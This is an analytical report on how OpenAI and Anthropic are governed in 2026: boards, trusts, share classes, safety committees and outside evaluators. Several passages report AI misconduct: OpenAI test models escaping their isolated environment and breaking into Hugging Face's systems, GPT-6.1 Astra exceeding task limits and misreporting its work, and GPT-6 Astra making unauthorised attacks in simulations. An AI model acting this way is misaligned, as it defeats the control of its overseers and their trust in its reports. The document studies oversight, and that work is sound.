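The California agreement sets no penalties, but the attorney general can sue in San Francisco if OpenAI breaks a promise. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. Members of the public are not parties to it, so they would have to persuade an official to act.

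An attorney general may have other priorities. Jennings formally represents all of humanity, but only Delaware's voters can remove her. An attorney general may also hesitate to sue a large employer that he or she wants to keep in the state. The California agreement opens by praising the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings, and its first clause keeps the headquarters there.

Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that it still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but much better than the original plan.

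### Who decides whether to release a model

The chief executive normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most serious risks, sets up a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, who recommend what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects their advice. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or a designated alternative makes the final decision. The committee oversees the process and can stop a release that Altman has approved.

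When the committee is busy, it will hold models up if it has to approve every release, but let them through if it can only object. The California agreement provides for an "effective approval right", to be set out in a contract between the company and the Foundation, which OpenAI has not published. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is vaguer and says only that the committee "may" oversee the company's safety determinations.

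The framework was out of date when Not For Private Gain examined it in September 2026. OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, so it did not mention the two separate boards or the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

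The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. This partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

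But Kolter's testimony did not establish which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. If the committee asked for another week to finish tests, OpenAI would have gained little by resisting, but it might resist if the committee blocked a release worth $50 billion.

The committee can also act only on what it knows. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed in May that the models were exchanging messages. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. The power to halt a release would not have helped, because the dangerous activity took place during testing. The committee could have demanded better safeguards,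 but only if it had known about the problem.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had any staff to help them supervise the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and in September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

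### Directors who sit on both boards

At the start of September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors.

Not For Private Gain counted six Foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a start-up that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, for example, and both directors who joined in July run banks that are OpenAI customers. The California agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

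The overlap makes the Foundation's power to remove company directors much less useful. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September and does not sit on the company's. If nobody else has joined or left, the Foundation has 11 directors, and a majority is six. Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of at least four people who are also directors of the company.

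Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreements protect the nonprofit better than earlier proposals did. But she thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" when the same people sit on both boards.

The overlap between the boards has a benefit, because directors who also sit on the company's board see its budgets and plans at first hand. Tasha McCauley complained that the old board depended on managers to keep it informed. A completely separate Foundation board would be freer to object, but might lack the information to recognize problems. Kolter's arrangement is an attempt to get both advantages, since he sees the company's information but owes no duty to its shareholders.

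Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second separate director about seven weeks before the deadline. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and is a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining was not an endorsement, and that the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

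On the forum LessWrong, a commenter replying to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argues that ties to OpenAI have led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity. The commenter expects Christiano to be less frank about AI companies from now on.

Christiano's appointment to the committee also limits his work for the government. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government can no longer use his help in testing any company's models.

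Aprill also pointed out that it is very hard to tell how well a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little. Not For Private Gain had this problem when it checked OpenAI's 20 commitments one by one in September 2026.

| Finding | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation's power to appoint directors, the committee's power to halt a release |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's contractual approval right, notice to the attorney general |
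| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Safety decisions based only on the mission, resources for the Foundation, a majority of independent directors |
| Partly compliant or uncertain | 2 | Protection of teenagers, committees of independent directors |
| Not yet due | 2 | A second separate director, the first annual public report |

"Presumed" usually meant no public sign of a breach. Critics with legal training who had studied the agreements for months could confirm only a quarter of the commitments. Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the two commitments that were not yet due. The other, a public report on OpenAI's progress towards its mission, was due around the end of October. The report could resolve many of these questions, but the agreement does not require it to cover the committee's decisions.

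### The shelved model and the stock market listing

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had fallen short on staying within the limits of its tasks and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less prone to "laziness" on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would continue without permission.

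OpenAI presented the decision as the company's own and did not name the person who made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, that would ordinarily be Altman or his designate. There is no public evidence that the committee ordered the decision or that either attorney general had any part in it. Managers may have expected the committee to object, in which case its power influenced them without being used. Without evidence of that, the episode is a better guide to how OpenAI's managers act than to how much control the Foundation has over them.

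The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 probably hurt OpenAI. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. The decision shows that a frontier AI developer will sometimes hold back a model when no one outside the company has ordered it to.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that it will put the public ahead of profit. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so managers who cared only about profit might have shelved it too. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that carried a small risk of disaster for everyone else. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised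 attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should make such decisions, because its rivals may choose differently.

The timing of OpenAI's stock market listing is even less informative. Anthropic listed in November 2026, while OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told employees in August that OpenAI would be public in 2027 or sooner. No public evidence shows who chose that timetable or why, so it would be wrong to credit the Foundation with delaying the listing.

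The terms of the listing will matter more than its date. Reducing the rights of the Class N shares would trigger the 21-day notice, but going public alone does not. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. If they do, new investors will be unable to choose the company's directors and will have to accept safety decisions that disregard their returns.

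### Musk's lawsuit and the enforcement of a charity's purpose

Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its charitable purpose himself by suing in 2024. He accused OpenAI, Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case. According to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, the jurors found that any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022.

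Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI has also taken OpenAI to that court in a separate case about trade secrets. Unless an appeal succeeds, the dismissal leaves OpenAI's structure as it is.

Musk calls his defeat a technicality, and the jury did decide only whether he had sued in time. Its verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission or what the attorneys general could claim. Neither of them was a party to the case, and California's attorney general reserved all rights in the agreement with OpenAI.

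The case shows why private enforcement is unreliable. A donor can wait too long, and may have motives that have little to do with the charity. OpenAI's lead lawyer described the suit as an attempt to sabotage a competitor, which was plausible because the donor who sued owned xAI. Most of the people OpenAI is supposed to benefit never gave it any money, so they would find it even harder to sue. An attorney general can sue without having been a donor, but can also decide not to, as both did here in return for promises.

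Even so, the public has learned more about how OpenAI's directors supervise the company from Musk's failed lawsuit than from the agreements. Kolter revealed the two formal delays under oath, and Taylor's description of the nonprofit and Ilya Sutskever's account of his memo also came from testimony in the case. The agreements entitle California's attorney general to question OpenAI's managers every quarter, but nothing about the content of those meetings is public.

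## Anthropic after its stock market listing: trustees, founders and shareholders

Attorneys general can supervise OpenAI because a charity controls it. No charity has ever controlled Anthropic, so its founders designed a trust, announced in 2023, to supervise the company. When they took Anthropic public in November 2026, they also gave themselves a special share that outvotes all the others on most questions. Investors bought $93.5 billion of stock on these terms, and the price rose 17% on 19 November, the first day of trading, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026).

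### The trust and the directors it chooses

When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, it based its case for the trust on externalities. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the terms they accept, but members of the general public have no contract with it and so cannot charge it for the risks they bear. Being a public benefit corporation does not make a company's directors accountable to the public, so Anthropic wanted "a different kind of stockholder" to whom a majority of its directors would have to answer.

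The trust holds a Class T share, which earns no money but lets the trust elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust could at first fill one of five board seats, rising to three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four.

The trust has five seats, and no trustee may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so neither shareholders nor the public vote on them. Paul Christiano, one of the original five, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, works in global health. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the trust looks like a body for good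 governance rather than AI safety.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named people. It shares Anthropic's aim of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Humanity is not a beneficiary that can sue the trustees, and no attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like the one California's has with OpenAI.

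Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the company's charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. An earlier post, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, found that the trust would get only five calendar days' notice of a sale of half the voting power or more, which leaves little time to study the sale and replace the directors who support it.

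Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. In loops's reading of the charter, it could do so only through the directors it chooses. The trustees also advise the board and managers, according to Anthropic's announcement of a new trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. But advisers depend on what managers tell them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself, while Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade their directors to halt one, or choose new directors.

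The trust can fill most of the board's seats, but its appointees have not always been a majority of the directors. According to loops, its appointees in October 2026 were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whose firm invested in the company. If the board split three to three, the chief executive had the casting vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

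Narasimhan joined only in April, so the trust's directors can have outnumbered the others for a few weeks in the spring at most. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives the insiders' shareholdings at the time of the listing, taken from the prospectus, and they include the same six directors and nobody in the fourth seat. The trustees could have fixed this by filling the vacancy.

The trust's power to elect most of the board has also had the side effect of helping management, because it leads Nasdaq to treat Anthropic as a controlled company and exempt it from some of the usual rules. One of these rules requires an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. She can therefore influence who joins the board that supervises her and her brother, although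 the trust has the final say on its own four seats.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public filing for its share sale, describes five classes of stock. The classes separate rights to profits from voting rights and divide the voting rights among several groups.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share on general matters | Yes |
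| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company that belongs to seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | None |

General matters include most shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders can therefore choose three of the seven directors, and the trustees can choose the other four. Public investors can vote on the first three, but cannot win without the founders' support.

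Class N shares let Google and Amazon own a large part of Anthropic without voting on its affairs. These shares usually turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic has also promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which will hold Class N shares and so will not vote either.

Class E gives staff a formal voice that OpenAI's employees lacked in 2023. Mowshowitz explains that Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. An employee who pledges nothing has little or no say, however many shares they own.

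### How four founders can outvote everyone else

The seven founders vote the Class F share through Founder LLC, in which each has one vote. Four of them can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, even if the other three founders and every other shareholder oppose them. The share's voting power adjusts automatically, so issuing more Class A stock never dilutes it.

A Class A shareholder's percentage of the general vote is about half their percentage of the Class A shares. Dario Amodei owned 3.2% of Class A after the listing, but all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote, so his shares carry about 1.6%. He also has one of the seven votes in Founder LLC, which a pension fund with the same number of shares would not have.

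| Votes cast together | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|
| One holder of 3.2% of Class A | 1.6% |
| The Class A shares of all seven founders | about 11% |
| Class F, directed by any four founders | 50.1% |
| Class F and the Class A shares of all seven founders | about 61% |
| Every shareholder except the founders | about 39% |

According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which worked from the final prospectus, if the members of Founder LLC cannot reach a majority, Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as Class A votes, provided enough Class A holders vote. Suppose one founder had left and the other six were divided three to three. If 60% of Class A votes supported a proposal, 60% of Class F votes would too, and it would pass. The founders' deadlock would thus let public investors decide the matter.

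The founders' control is less concentrated than Elon Musk's control of SpaceX or Mark Zuckerberg's of Meta. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him, and any four of them could in principle vote him off the board, unless Founder LLC's rules require more than a majority. Sharing control gives valuable protection against one person's bad judgment, but it does not make the founders answerable to anyone else. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that Anthropic told buyers of Class A stock that they could not swing a general vote "regardless of how they vote".

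### When founder control ends

Founder control begins to end when Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, or about 18 months in total, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement. It has no fixed end date, and it does not end if the founders' stakes fall below a certain size.

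Before that happens, control could pass to a very small group. When only three members are left, any two of them form a majority and can direct the whole 50.1%. If the share keeps its votes during the final 450 days, one or two people could direct them for more than a year. No votes return to the public until five of the seven founders have died or resigned.

Class E shares disappear when Class F shares do, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Class A holders then decide general matters and elect the directors the trust does not choose, while the trust still chooses most of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

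Shareholders would still face a delay in replacing directors. The board would be divided into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, with only about a third of the directors up for election in any year. The Standard notes that large American companies once used this arrangement to keep out hostile bidders but have mostly abandoned it. The arrangement would slow down a bidder who wanted to replace the safety-minded directors, as well as investors with a good reason to replace poor ones.

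### Who can overrule the trustees?

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said it expected to make most changes to the trust with the trustees' agreement. But "failsafe" provisions would also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained control of more board seats. Anthropic argued that it might need to correct a mistake because it was testing a new idea, and that this need would shrink as it gained experience.

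It did not specify how large the majority had to be. Accounts from before the listing treated the provisions as an investor override, and one put the threshold at 85%. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* discussed who owned the shares that would count. It quoted a report that some large investors' shares would not count and that Series B shares had no votes. FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, had originally bought many of the Series B shares.

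Two readers of Anthropic's charter found nothing in it that would let shareholders override the trust. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* concluded that the Class T share would last forever unless the trust chose to convert it. In October 2026, loops also found that conversion required the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders, and inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the Trust Agreement. The charter could therefore fully protect the share while the Trust Agreement allowed shareholders to dissolve the trust that holds it.

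Neither the Trust Agreement nor the Voting Agreement had been published by that month. The trust seems to be a party to the Voting Agreement, which could limit whom it appoints. A third private contract, the Investors' Rights Agreement, probably gave the preferred investors' director some powers before the listing. Bilanz still described the trust's rules as undisclosed on 22 October, four days before Anthropic published its prospectus.

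Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, whereas others had expected investors to have that power. Libnanews adds that the final prospectus sets conditions for amending the Class T share that are separate from the rules that end founder control, but does not specify the majority required.

The founders' holdings matter whether or not Class F votes count. If changing the trust required 85% of the votes and only Class A counted, outside investors could not change it without the seven founders, who own about 22% of Class A. At a threshold of two-thirds, outside investors could change it alone, but only with about 86% of the shares that the founders do not own. If Class F counted too, nobody could reach either threshold without the founders.

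If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees have less to fear from investors and more from management. Founders and staff may be more willing than outside shareholders to give up money for safety, and some employees' pledges to give shares to charity are some evidence of this. But founders and staff also do the work that the trustees are supposed to check. A trustee who thought Anthropic was training a dangerous model would have to convince the people training it, or hope they didn't use their votes against the trustees.

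Defenders can reply that five trustees who choose their successors need someone to oversee them, and that founders and employees know far more about the company than fund managers do. This is a good reason to let founders and employees challenge the trustees, but a weaker reason to let them win without showing outsiders their evidence.

### Could the trust dismiss the chief executive?

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A spokesperson explained in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust elects directors but has no power to remove the chief executive or any other employee.

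That is true, but trustees who wanted to remove Dario Amodei could appoint directors who agreed with them. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat of the OpenAI crisis.

The trustees would need four votes on a full board to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. In October they had three directors, and even they had no duty to follow the trust's instructions. If he were dismissed, the founders, unlike Altman, could elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose and, on Mowshowitz's reading, join with employees to overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees could vote as well as threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did to get Altman back.

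The arrangement therefore makes a sudden dismissal less likely, as Israel told investors. It also protects a chief executive who deserves to be dismissed, as long as he keeps the support of the other founders and enough of the staff. Stability helps investors and customers in either case, but it helps the public only if the chief executive is making good decisions.

### Who made the difficult decisions of 2026?

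Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when public benefit is costly. Three decisions in 2026 provide some evidence.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The earlier version committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and the new one removed that binding promise. The change cost Anthropic nothing and freed it from a commitment that could have become very expensive.

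Under the 2024 version of the policy, the board had to consult the trust before approving changes, but the trust could not veto them. The directors it had chosen were not yet a majority of the board. The trust's existence was not enough to save a commitment that many people saw as Anthropic's most distinctive, though the episode does not show how a majority chosen by the trustees would have voted.

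Anthropic's defence is that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. Mowshowitz finds the same reasoning in the prospectus, which presents slowing frontier development as something the whole industry must do together. The argument has merit, because a careful developer that falls behind loses customers and influence. But a company can use it to justify dropping almost any burdensome promise, and outsiders cannot easily tell when it is true.

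In the second decision, in April, Anthropic instead withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. About two months later it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic gave up some sales in those two months, though the announcement also advertised how capable its models were. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Outsiders could therefore check part of the company's reasoning. No public evidence shows that the trustees asked for the restriction, or that managers would have released the model if there had been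 no trustees.

The third decision came on 30 November, eleven days after trading began. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

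Releasing a new model six weeks late would cost Anthropic roughly $0.9 billion if the model would have raised revenue by a tenth. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), or about $9.3 billion every six weeks. The company keeps selling its existing models during the delay, so it loses only what the new one would have added. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

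The benefit may also be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a serious weakness, but that is hard to judge from outside.

The delay is evidence against the prediction that a stock market listing makes any costly caution impossible. It also goes a little further than the prospectus, in which Anthropic had downplayed slowing down alone. But the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation could have defended a six-week delay as good for long-term business. Anthropic's unusual structure mattered mainly because angry investors could not vote the founders out afterwards.

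A commentary written before the listing, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, asked who could say "not yet" to Anthropic's next training run. It considered the company's own policy, its customers, its suppliers of computing power, public shareholders and the trust, and suggested that only the trust might still be able to. In November, however, the chief executive announced the delay. He may have consulted the trustees, but there is no public sign that they required the delay, so he could presumably shorten it as easily as he announced it.

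None of the three decisions shows the trustees overruling the founders. They may never have needed to, since people who share a mission will often agree about how to pursue it. The trust could also have influenced managers who wanted to avoid a dispute. But it is still unclear whether the trust would stop a release worth $50 billion.

### The founders' defence and the case against them

Anthropic argues in its prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). All seven left OpenAI together over its direction and have stayed together since. Founder control also makes it harder for a hostile bidder to buy the company and discard its safety policies. Dividing power between founders and trustees prevents either group from deciding everything alone, at least while they disagree.

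The obvious objection is that these people chose themselves. The founders became the members of Founder LLC and left out Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder. A board that included the founders chose the first trustees, those trustees elected the next ones, and the trust now elects most of the board. Each step may have selected excellent people, but those who bear the risks without owning shares never had a vote.

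Anthropic candidly conceded in 2023 that the trust was an experiment it was not ready to recommend to others. Someone also has to choose the first people to run a new kind of company. But others need to be able to check the experiment's results. If the trustees' rules and reasons stay private, observers will struggle to tell whether the trust rarely needs to act or is unable to.

A second worry is that the founders think alike. Dividing a vote among seven people improves a decision only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each founder judges a risk correctly 70% of the time and they judge independently, a majority will be right about 87% of the time. If they all rely on the same information and assumptions, they will be right or wrong together, and the majority will be right only 70% of the time. The founders have worked together for years and get much of their information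 from the same company, so their seven votes probably improve a decision much less than seven independent votes would.

Anthropic says its culture is "low-ego" and "truth-seeking", which would help if true. Four directors from other backgrounds could also help, especially if they had their own source of technical advice. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have run or managed large companies, but none is known for research on AI safety. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee.

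Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million before fees, and the founders were the only existing holders who sold. Dario Amodei kept about 237 million shares and options, worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price, and the other six founders have similar holdings. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $2.3 billion.

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth from the company. If they do, Dario Amodei's remaining fifth would still be worth about $4.6 billion at that price, but he would have less to gain personally from a risky release. Some temptation would remain, because a founder who cares about his charities may want to give them as much as possible.

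Giving shares away barely affects the founders' power, because Class F keeps its 50.1% however many shares they own. Dario Amodei can also vote 4.6 million shares that now belong to charitable funds. Musk or Zuckerberg would eventually lose control by selling or donating enough stock, but Anthropic's founders could donate nearly all of theirs and still decide general votes. They would then have little financial reason to put profit first, but also little to lose from a careless decision.

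The trustees have no stake in the company, but the directors they choose do. Narasimhan has an interest in shares worth about $17 million at the first day's close, while Hastings and Liddell each have stock awards worth about $0.9 million. A charitable fund that Hastings set up was interested in buying up to $300 million more in the offering, and Liddell and his wife up to $3 million. These sums may not matter much to rich people, and a director with some stock has a reason to watch how managers spend money. Still, Anthropic's promise of financial independence applies to the trustees and not to the directors, who make the decisions.

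Investors knew most of this when they bought. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the prospectus warned that Anthropic might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the public's benefit. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* adds that it also warned that the interests of the trust and the founders might differ from those of other shareholders. Demand for the shares was still reportedly nearly seven times the supply. The warnings are a good answer to the complaint that Anthropic tricked its investors, but they don't address the concerns of people who never bought shares.

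Anthropic also has more money than most companies that try to defy their investors. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and received another $91.6 billion, before costs, from the listing. But it has committed to spend about $901 billion on computing and other infrastructure, four times the total of the two. To pay for this, it needs rapid growth, more outside capital or both. It has promised $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, most of it under contracts it cannot cancel. Google and Amazon get almost no votes from their Class N shares, but as suppliers they could still put pressure on Anthropic, as Microsoft did on OpenAI in 2023.

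## Evaluators and employees at Anthropic and OpenAI: who else sees the evidence

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee depend on managers for most of what they know. In September 2026, both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. By early November, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says the company objected to how he had talked to an evaluator. The same evaluator had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but could not publish most of its best evidence.

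### How a warning travels through a company

A warning about a model usually starts with a researcher or engineer who sees something odd. That person has to recognise that it matters and tell a manager. The manager has to tell the executives who decide on releases, and the executives have to tell the directors. Investors, evaluators and the public usually hear later and get an edited version.

A warning can get lost without anyone hiding it. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's engineers did not understand the wider significance of what they had seen in May until an audit in July. At Anthropic, nobody noticed a gap in one of the classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests, for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document. A rule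 that managers must tell directors everything would not have helped, because the managers didn't know either.

If warnings have to pass through four steps, and each step passes on 80% of the serious ones, only 41% of the serious warnings reach the directors. The people at each step may have sensible reasons for stopping a particular warning, since most turn out to be minor and directors who received all of them would not read any of them properly.

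Companies also change who collects warnings. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This may put safety checks closer to the people who build the products, but it removes a team whose job was to look at catastrophic risks as a whole.

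Directors and trustees can look for problems instead of waiting to hear about them. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so.

### What the companies promised evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Later that month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page accord that included independent evaluation but did not explain how it should work.

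In private negotiations as late as 5 October, however, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, which would make it harder to steal secrets but also harder for staff to speak freely.

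A week later, Anthropic announced its terms. Six employees of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, now have company laptops, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access.

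| Tier | Evaluator named | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

If METR thinks Anthropic has misjudged a risk, it can publish that opinion. If Anthropic makes METR cut something, METR can disclose the cut and argue that it was wrong, without revealing what was removed. But under the agreement, METR cannot delay a release or take the dispute to a judge or regulator who could settle it. *Who Can Say No?* describes outsiders at most AI companies in much the same way, as able to ask, warn or publish but not to stop anything.

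OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 9 October, it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. However, it had already let outsiders in for particular jobs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

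METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. They also admitted that they had worried about deterring other companies from inviting investigators after a serious incident, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Even without a threat, an evaluator that works by invitation has a reason to go easy on the company that invites it. This is true even if, like METR, it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so losing a company's goodwill would not threaten its finances, but it cannot buy access to unreleased models.

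### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

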